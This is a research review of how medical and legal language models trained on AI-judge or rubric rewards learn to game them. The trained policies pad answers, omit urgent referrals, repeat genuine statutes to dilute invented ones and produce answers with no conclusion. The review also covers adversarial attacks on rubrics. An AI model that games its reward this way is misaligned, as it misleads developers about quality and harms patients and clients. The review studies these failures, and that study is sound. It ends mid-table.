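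Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with physician-written criteria, using either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both runs, the reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. A judge can therefore credit answers by mistake even when physicians write the criteria, and using the newer small model did not prevent this. Each setting had only one training run.

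To test whether the judges relied on the required content, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version removed everything that satisfied the criterion and kept the general remarks, and the other did the reverse. The training judges then graded both versions.

| Judge | Kept the credit after losing the required content | Kept the credit after losing general remarks |
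|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A careful judge would have withdrawn nearly all the credits in the middle column. GPT-4o-mini withdrew credit only 11 percentage points more often when the required content was removed than when general remarks were. For GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was 25 points. These results suggest that general remarks on the right topic are often enough to keep the credit. The percentages are not an error rate for ordinary answers, because some answers may never have contained the required content and GPT-5.5 may not have removed all of it from the others.

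One such mistake can reverse the effect of a training update on an answer. Suppose GRPO compares four answers with rewards of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. Their average is 0.525, so the update makes the answer that scored 0.55 more likely. If the judge gave that answer 0.10 for a question it doesn't contain, its correct reward is 0.45 and the correct average is 0.50, so the update should have made it less likely.

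### Whether experts would side with the reference judges

These measurements are only as good as the reference judges' agreement with experts. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well each judge matched medical and science experts' labels with macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on passes and fails and averages the two, so that a judge can't do well just by giving the more common verdict. The three reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 across the two subjects. The medical results were:

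| Judge | Macro-F1 against medical experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, weak training judge | 76.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, strong training judge | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 |
| All three reference judges rejecting | 80.5 |

The strong training judge matches the experts about as well as the reference judges do, so these scores give little reason to trust the reference judges over it when they reject a criterion that it accepts. Rejection by three models from different companies is better evidence than rejection by one, but part of the 15–21% exploitation rate may come from the reference judges' own errors. The weak judge's results are more reliable because it agrees less with the experts and its disagreements with the reference judges grew so much during training.

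The paper calls its exploitation rates a lower bound because split votes do not count as wrong. The rates are a lower bound on disagreement with the panel, but not necessarily on disagreement with experts, because the panel may sometimes be too strict. For example, a physician might accept a point that an answer clearly implies but does not state.

Another limitation is that the expert labels cover answers from older models, not from models trained to score well with a judge. The study also ran training only once per setting, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary with a different random seed. But the weak-judge pattern appeared in both subjects and at all three model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

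*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared grades from Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as its training judge, with grades from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Before training, 27.5% of the criteria were marked as met by Doubao-lite but not by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, that share was 46.2%, 44.3% and 44.1% in the three runs.

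It is less certain how much of the new disagreement is over-credit. On an existing set of physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65, and it did worst on criteria about complex responses. After training, the policy wrote answers about four times as long, so some of the disagreement may come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro misjudging them.

AI judges may also agree with each other more than with doctors. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), which trains a model to interview patients, GPT-4.1 and two licensed physicians rescored 40 cases that a small AI evaluator had already scored. The evaluator's rankings correlated at about 0.52 with GPT-4.1's but only about 0.24 with the physicians'. The sample is small, but it suggests that agreement between models shouldn't be treated as agreement with experts.

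### What physicians have compared directly

In the most direct test, physicians would grade answers from before and after training on each criterion, then count how many of the judge's credits they reject in each set. No published study appears to have done all of this for a medical model trained on an AI judge's rewards, though a few have done part of it.

*ResidencyRL*, a Google project (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), compared Gemini 3.5 Flash before and after training it on about 57,000 simulated patient consultations. Another Gemini model judged the diagnosis, treatment plan, history-taking, communication and notes, and took off points for invented information or dangerous actions. The judge had each patient's true diagnosis, which makes mistakes easier to catch than in the rubric runs above.

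Board-certified physicians then compared 97 pairs of consultations by the original and trained models, without knowing which was which.

| Question | Preferred trained model | Tie | Preferred original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 2.1% | 10.3% |
| Safety of the treatment plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |

The trained model's biggest advantage was in gathering information thoroughly, where physicians preferred it 90.7% of the time. They found no significant difference in how often the models made things up. In a separate blinded review of 100 cancer cases, oncologists liked the trained model's more targeted histories but noted that it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm a patient.

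These results show that training on an AI judge's rewards can produce improvements that physicians recognise. But the physicians compared whole consultations and did not check the judge's verdicts, so the results don't show how often the judge was right to give credit. A policy can receive a lot of false credit and still improve overall, as the weak-judge policy did on HealthBench.

*CLR-voyance* also had physicians compare a model's answers from before and after training. The judge used in training knew what happened later in each patient's hospital stay. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the final model to the original in 89.5% of comparisons on spine cases, and two family doctors preferred it in 62.7% on obesity cases. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, while the family doctors wanted the main answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. But the developers had also merged the trained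 model with the original, which raised its score on their own test by 7 points, so the preferences do not show how much the judge's rewards helped.

Physicians in that study also graded the final model's answers against the rubrics. The judge agreed with 76.7% of their verdicts, for a kappa of 0.42, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper describes this agreement as substantial, but 0.42 is moderate on the scale it cites. GPT-5, a much larger and stronger model, also had a kappa of 0.42 with the physicians when it graded the answers.

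*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) compared graders with doctors on 200 verdicts about its trained model's answers and found F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.85. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), three physicians compared two trained versions of a model, and in *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated the criteria instead of the answers. The verdict checks in *HuatuoGPT-3* and *CLR-voyance* come closest to testing whether training made the judge's mistakes more common, but both cover only the trained model. A full test would also need physicians' verdicts on the original model's answers.

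## Medical answers that meet the criteria and are still worse

Even a judge that applied every criterion correctly could reward the worse of two answers if the rubric had gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such gaps in their medical run with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They collected the policy's answers to 500 questions before and after training. The three frontier models on their reference panel then compared each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without.

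With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. When they compared whole answers without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. A better judge would not settle this conflict, since the same three models judged both ways.

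In the comparison without a rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The last column gives the changes Mahmoud and colleagues found when they repeated the test on HealthBench questions, which were not used in training. Changes were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
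| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The fall in factual correctness looks the most serious, but it is partly a result of the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. An answer three times as long as another, with the same proportion of errors, would therefore get a lower mark. That may be the right way to mark medical advice, since one wrong dose can hurt a patient even if everything else in the answer is correct. Still, no physicians made this comparison, and the surgeons in *CLR-voyance* liked exhaustive answers.

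Overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, fell less with the strong training judge than with the weak one. In medicine it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65.

### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the remaining loss by giving far more weight to what an answer includes than to what it avoids. A model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, criteria for avoiding something carried 8.6%, and criteria that fit neither group carried 1.1%.

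| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All inclusion criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
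| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All avoidance criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Rubrics easily become imbalanced in this way because someone writing one for the baby with a fever can list the questions a good reply should ask, but can't list every false or distracting thing a reply might say. The policy then earns more reward by adding material. The largest rise was in the criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet by telling every user to consult a healthcare provider.

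Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average during training. To see whether length and reward moved together, the researchers compared answers to the same question at eight points in training. Comparing different questions would have been misleading, because hard questions tend to produce both fewer satisfied criteria and more errors. When an answer met more inclusion criteria than usual for its question, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more claims (0.44) and to make more false claims (0.20). The correlation with the proportion of claims that were false was about zero, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, not from each claim becoming less reliable. Avoidance criteria showed no correlation with length.

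This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. Length, claims and satisfied criteria all rise during training, so they would correlate across checkpoints even if something else caused all three increases. HealthBench gives avoidance criteria more weight (22.5%), and the reversal there was weaker, affecting 33% of questions with two clear winners. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because the policy never trained on HealthBench rubrics. A proper test would require retraining the policy with a different balance of criteria.

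### Buying back a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, offers a rival explanation, that the fault lies in adding up the points. In one training question, a person has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Stating that the pain followed the accident earns 8 points, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain earns 7. Suppose telling the person to get urgent care earns 10. A policy that omits this advice can more than make up the 10 points with two easy sentences about the accident and whiplash.

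In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount to the reward however hard it is to meet and whatever else the answer gets wrong. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while a reminder to drink fluids takes almost none. If both criteria carry the same weight, the reward does not encourage the model to recognise the emergency any more than to give the reminder.

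The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times on medical questions and rubrics from RubricHub, which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. They then used HealthBench to measure rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and include the two for the fever question.

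Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, so a developer who tracked only coverage would have thought the run was successful, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the decline came early in training. In a repeat of the 4B runs, appropriateness on 300 questions fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters, and in one answer the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Some consensus criteria require a clear referral, so an answer that contains the right decision can still fail them if the decision is hard to find.

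Physicians wrote these criteria, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. Two other models gave quite different scores for the same kinds of answers:

| Model applying the physicians' criteria | Untrained model | After training on a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family | 78.0 | 69.8 |

All three show a fall, so the direction is fairly secure, but the size depends heavily on the grader. Clinicians might put it anywhere in this range or outside it. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared whole answers without seeing the criteria, they preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94%, respectively, of the medical pairs with a clear winner. The reversal in Mahmoud and colleagues' study therefore also appears with different judges and a different policy.

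### Controls for length, judge, drift and data

To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the medical training at a time and repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
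| Weighted sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely helped. New weights that tripled the value of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate items, and penalized needless tests didn't help either. A small KL penalty reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. A larger penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, with answers of about 4,100 characters.

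The two changes that helped without strongly restricting learning kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the verdicts were converted into a reward. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using an overall rating from a judge that read the whole rubric recovered slightly more. Coverage was higher with either change.

The data control used ordinary supervised training, where the model imitates example answers. Each example came from RubricHub and had the highest rubric score of six answers. The trained model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, so high-scoring examples alone did not cause the collapse. This comparison is less exact than the others because the examples also covered science, writing and dialogue.

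The judge control changed only the model that graded the finished policies. Every run with rubric rewards used Doubao-mini as its training judge, so judge errors could still account for part of the fall, especially because disagreement between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a judge from the Doubao family grew during training.

### Testing the incentive before training

The researchers also tested the reward without any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, and adding correct but unrequested material added 22.7. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. These last two changes are negligible, since rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward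 by 1.1.

A policy could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more condition and still score higher. But the weighted sum may not be the only reason. If a criterion requires the key recommendation, a response that omits it should lose that criterion's weight. The score would not reflect the omission if the rubric had no such criterion, or if the judge still gave credit after the content was removed, as Fan and Yoon's judges often did.

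### Groups that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, divides each rubric into two to five groups that correspond to stages of care. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels its points whatever else the answer contains. The reward is

R = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + WₖGₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

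Wⱼ is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group j. Gⱼ is 1 if the answer meets all the group's requirements, avoids all behaviour the group penalizes and does not trigger the failure clause. Otherwise it is 0. In practice, a model rewrites each group as a short paragraph before training, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph.

For the car accident, the groups are recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the answer omits urgent evaluation, treats the situation as non-urgent or gives no guidance about not eating or drinking. Here are three invented answers scored both ways, again assuming that the urgent referral is worth 10 points in the original rubric:

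| Answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Long, meets everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long, meets everything except the urgent referral | 223/233 = 0.96 | 174/233 = 0.75 |
| Short, with the referral and clear wording, but only a third of the points for causes and tests | 130/233 = 0.56 | 79/233 = 0.34 |

Leaving out the referral now lowers the score by 0.25 instead of 0.04, and extra detail about whiplash can't restore the emergency group's score. But the long answer without a referral still scores about 0.4 higher than the short answer with one, as it did before. ProRubric stops easy criteria from compensating for hard ones within a group, but points still add up across groups.

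Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose the criteria in a group are independent and a policy meets all but one of them 80% of the time. Raising its success on the remaining one by 10 percentage points increases the expected reward by 8% of the group's weight. If it meets all the others only 5% of the time, the same improvement adds only 0.5%. The policy therefore gains very little from meeting an easy criterion in a group it usually fails.

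At 4B, ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and raised coverage to 35.0. At 8B, appropriateness reached 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. But the 4B result is almost identical to that of a single overall rating, and a version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3, so the paper does not claim that all-or-nothing groups are best. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

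The edits had similarly mixed results. Under ProRubric, naming an item added 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and including a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 2.2, possibly because the untrained model was already failing many of the relevant groups, so its score had little room to fall.

### Why ProRubric stays below the untrained model

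The ProRubric policy still scores 17 points below the model it started from on appropriateness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as a trade-off in which the untrained model does well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that miss most of the detailed requirements, while ProRubric loses some appropriateness but gains 8 points of coverage. The paper also acknowledges that adding material still raises the score because points add up across groups. ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters, about three times as long as the untrained model's.

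The second point is more convincing than the first. The supervised model scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench coverage, so a 4B model can improve on both measures at once. However, supervised training lowered scores on some other tests, including a medical exam. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 to ProRubric also gave a better balance for anyone who puts appropriateness first, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. Some of the loss in appropriateness therefore comes from how strongly training optimizes an imperfect reward.

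It is also uncertain whether ProRubric improved the answers overall. When the two judges compared whole medical answers without criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer over the untrained model's in 67% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic

The two explanations are compatible, and another experiment supports both. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

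| Appropriateness | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding a missing requirement recovered 8.2 points even with the weighted sum, as Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation would predict. Changing the aggregation recovered 10.8, and doing both recovered 17.1. However, the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure, so it was likely to bring some improvement. The training judge's marks on it also depended more on length than on medical errors. The judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding extra terms from the rubric raised that to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%.

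ProRubric doesn't separate the two explanations either, because its failure clauses add things to avoid. The run that only grouped the existing criteria is the cleanest evidence for the arithmetic explanation. Grouping alone worked in medicine and dialogue but helped little in science, where the criteria already required substantial reasoning and rewriting them as groups helped more.

### When models write the criteria

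Models wrote RubricHub's rubrics, and people might have written better ones. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written and human-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers in chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. Medicine was not a separate category. They chose difficult pairs, and in many the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote the human rubrics from the instruction, without seeing the answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the answer people preferred, so guessing would score 50%.

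| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as their strong one. On these pairs, GPT-4o-mini with a human rubric scored 17 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B with a rubric it wrote itself. Sampling more model-written rubrics or having the model refine them did not close the gap.

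The five automatic methods of generating criteria that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered only 26–54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of their criteria matched nothing in the human rubric, though an unmatched criterion may still be reasonable. In one case, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires asking for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3%. A medical rubric with the same flaw would reward specific advice about a baby's fever even if the answer never asked the baby's age.

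Human criteria did not prevent every mistake. In another case, a request required a real NFL quarterback, but a judge chose an answer with a fictional one because the answer met four of the five criteria. The judge let the criteria that were met compensate for the failed requirement, as a weighted sum can.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model-written rubrics reward dishonest answers. Each task asked for an answer that the supplied evidence could not support. One asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials and gave no such figure. One criterion in a model-written rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer giving that figure scored 100, while an honest answer that explained why the evidence gave no probability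 scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks, and another model tried to exploit each rubric. On 8–26% of tasks, depending on the rubric writer, an answer that broke the task's honesty rules scored at least as high as the honest answer. On 45 especially hard tasks the range was 36–98%, compared with 0% for rubrics built from the honesty rules. Those rubrics are a demanding comparison, because they describe the trap, which an ordinary expert might miss. The rates also depend on which model checks for violations. For one set of 45 answers, three checkers gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

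A deliberate attacker that can read the rubric is a harsher test than training, where the policy sees only rewards. Qin and colleagues also had a model write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without trying to exploit anything. On 13 of the tasks, at least one answer was honest, and selecting by the model-written rubric yielded an honest answer every time. Choosing the best of five puts much less pressure on the rubric than a full training run does, so training probably falls between the two tests.

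Attacking a rubric before training starts can also improve it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a flawed answer that met every criterion and another revise the rubric to catch the flaw, for up to seven rounds. If a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a revision adds the missing check. On nine general test sets, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the best competing method. In one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, which suggests that more precise criteria can help without making a rubric much longer.

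Policies trained on the revised rubrics also scored best on 13 of 15 measures. But models confirmed the flaws, a model graded the results, and the main experiments did not compare the revised rubrics with human-written ones.

The advantage of human-written rubrics is less clear in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers worked about as well for training as physicians' rubrics, so access to expert knowledge may matter more than who writes the criteria. However, they measured coverage on HealthBench, which can rise while answers become less appropriate.

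## Padded citations and missing conclusions in legal training

A reward can measure one of the things a lawyer would check in a memo and leave out the others. A lawyer reviewing the memo described earlier, on whether an employee can still sue over a dismissal, would confirm that each cited statute and case exists and says what the memo claims. The lawyer would also check whether those authorities support the argument and whether the memo tells the client if it is too late to sue.

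Two experiments from 2026 show shortcuts that legal rewards can leave open. In one, the reward matched citations against a database, and the policy repeated genuine statutes until they outnumbered the invented ones. In the other, the reward was a hand-written formula, and the policy wrote long, legal-sounding answers, most of which never reached a conclusion. Neither reward came from an AI judge, so the experiments don't show how often an AI judge would credit these shortcuts.

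### Repeating genuine statutes

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict the outcomes of Chinese court cases. After supervised training on about 2.7 million examples, they continued with reinforcement learning. One of their rewards checks whether the statutes cited in the model's reasoning are real. For each citation, a program finds the closest provision in a database. The citation counts as genuine if the name and number match and the quoted wording appears in the official text. The reward is

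genuine citations / all citations

or zero if there are no citations. Because every mention counts separately, repeating a genuine statute dilutes the invented ones. Suppose an answer needs two statutes, cites one correctly and invents the other:

| Version of the answer | Genuine citations | Invented citations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Repeats the genuine statute eight more times | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
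| Deletes the invented statute | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Replaces it with the right one | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second version is no better than the first, but its reward is much higher. The last two versions get the same reward even though one lacks a statute needed for the case. A policy that can't identify its wrong citations can still raise its reward by repeating the citation it rates most likely to be correct.

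Hu and colleagues tested whether this would happen in training by running GRPO with the citation reward on throughout, alongside their usual rewards for correct results. They compared three models on the same set of cases. The legal task score measures how well the statutes the model applies match those in the court's judgment. It counts each statute once, so repeating a statute does not raise the score.

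| Model | Citation reward | Legal task score | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 0.667 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Citation reward always on | 0.934 | 0.669 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Citation reward retired | 0.761 | 0.681 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the reward always on, citations per answer and mentions of each relevant statute both roughly quadrupled, so nearly all the growth was repetition. Before reinforcement learning, about 1.5 of the 3.18 citations in an average answer were not genuine. If an average answer after training still had 1.5 such citations out of 12.46, about 88% would be genuine. So repetition could explain most of the reward's rise from 0.542 to 0.934, though the policy may also have invented somewhat fewer statutes.

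The remedy in the last row makes the citation reward temporary. Every 100 steps, the researchers test the policy on a separate set of cases. If its best score has improved by less than 0.0005 over the last four tests, they switch off the extra reward and restore the best version of the policy from when that reward was on. In the full method, they then try the next extra reward, using only one at a time. The rewards for correct results stay on throughout.

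Retiring the reward prevented most of the padding, although answers still contained more citations than before reinforcement learning. The gain in the legal task score is small, and the paper reports only one result per setting. A larger comparison with six extra rewards also favored retiring them. The model averaged 0.7667 on the main benchmark before reinforcement learning, 0.7684 with only the rewards for correct results, 0.7671 with all six extra rewards on at once, and 0.7786 when the researchers introduced and retired them in turn.

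This method can require up to 80% more training steps, because restoring an earlier version of the model discards the training done since then. It also needs a test score that reflects real quality. Hu and colleagues could compare their model's predictions with court judgments, but a memo advising a client usually has no correct answer to check it against.

### Long answers without a conclusion

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, left correctness out of the reward altogether. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, covering topics such as hearsay, court jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The reward was

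1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at three either way. The instructions told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 test questions, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
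| Accuracy when the model gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell because most responses contained no answer. About 11% contained one, and about 66% of those were right, which gives the overall 7%. The 66% figure is based on only about 35 responses, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right.

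In one example, the correct answer to a question about a consumer contract was "Yes". The original model wrote only "Answer: Yes". The trained model wrote 203 words about how a contract survives when one of its clauses is invalid, but never answered the question.

The model may have learned to avoid answering, or it may have reached the length limit before it could answer. The experiment limited each response to 256 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than fit within that limit. Average length grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and ended at exactly 256. Since the answer had to come last, the limit would have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't separate the two explanations without testing the trained model under a higher limit, which they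 have not yet done.

They also offer a proof that never answering is an optimal strategy under this reward. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long, citation-heavy text whether or not it gives an answer. But then adding "Answer: Yes" to a long response doesn't lower the reward, so there is no incentive to leave it out. Omitting it could raise the reward only when the response is near the length limit and those tokens could be used for text that is rewarded more. Truncation is therefore the more natural explanation, though the model could still have learned to evade the question.

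Sahoo and Shenk suggest several fixes, none of which they tested. Two simple ones are to ask for the answer first and to stop rewarding length before the response reaches the limit. Another is to reward correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under the formula, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so the reward for a correct answer would have to be more than about 2 points for the short response to score as well.

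They also propose counting only citations found in a case-law database. Their own citation check was very weak, because it accepted any case name if both parties' names had at least three letters. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's responses to the smaller test set passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. A database would catch invented cases, but it would not stop padding. Hu and colleagues' reward already used one, and their policy padded its citations even though it was also rewarded for correct results. A simple count could be easier to exploit than their ratio, because each repeat of a genuine citation would raise the count until it reached the cap.

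### An AI judge that checks the court's issues

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to provide the reward. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments. Gemini-2.0-Flash turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the main claim at the top and the questions that decide it below. For example, when a family sues an insurer over a death, the lower issues include whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident.

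The policy receives the facts and the claim, and predicts the court's order. The judge then checks whether the response addresses each issue and reaches the same conclusion as the court. The score out of 10 is

5 × (1 if the final order is right, otherwise 0) + 2 × (share of issues covered) + 3 × (share of issues covered and decided correctly)

Suppose there are four issues below the main claim. Three invented responses would score as follows:

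| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Right order, covers all four issues, decides three correctly | 5 + 2 + 2.25 = 9.25 |
| Right order, covers one issue and decides it correctly | 5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 6.25 |
| Wrong order, covers all four issues, decides two correctly | 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.50 |

GRPO training with Gemma-3-27B as the judge raised Gemma-3-4B's average test score from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 scored by the much larger judge. A different model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, graded the test. When the reward depended only on the final order, the score reached just 4.31. The model trained on the full score, which also rewarded the reasoning, predicted the final order more accurately than the one rewarded only for the order.

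The gain therefore held under an evaluator that had not supplied the reward. But there was only one such evaluator, it came from the same company as the training judge, and it had also built the issue trees. The researchers ran the training only once.

The trained policy also covered fewer of the court's issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to skip uncertain issues because a wrong conclusion on one can lead to a wrong conclusion on the main claim. The score does not reward skipping directly, since an issue that is covered but decided wrongly still earns some credit. If they are right, the incentive to skip comes from the five points for the final order, though no experiment tests this. The missing issues matter because a lawyer may need to prepare for an argument even if it is likely to fail.

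The reward also does not depend on whether citations are genuine. Lee and colleagues excluded this deliberately, because courts can cite many different cases for the same rule. They found at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers attached to one point of law, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. Marking every other case as wrong would have penalised good answers. However, a response could therefore include an invented precedent without losing points, and the study did not measure whether training made this more common.

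Seven licensed Korean lawyers, working in two groups, checked the grading method on 44 responses containing 300 issues. The two groups agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (read on the same scale as kappa). Agreement between the lawyers and the GPT and Gemini judges ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Gemini-2.0-Flash, the test evaluator, tended to give too much credit for coverage and correctness because it accepted legal concepts that were similar but not equivalent. The responses came from 12 existing models, so the lawyers did not review any from the trained policy.

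### How well AI judges rank legal answers

A judge used for training has to tell better answers from worse ones. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote rubrics, and an AI model or a simple rule scored the answers. Five master's students in law then checked which answer in each pair was better. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

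| Judge | Question and answers only | With a reference answer |
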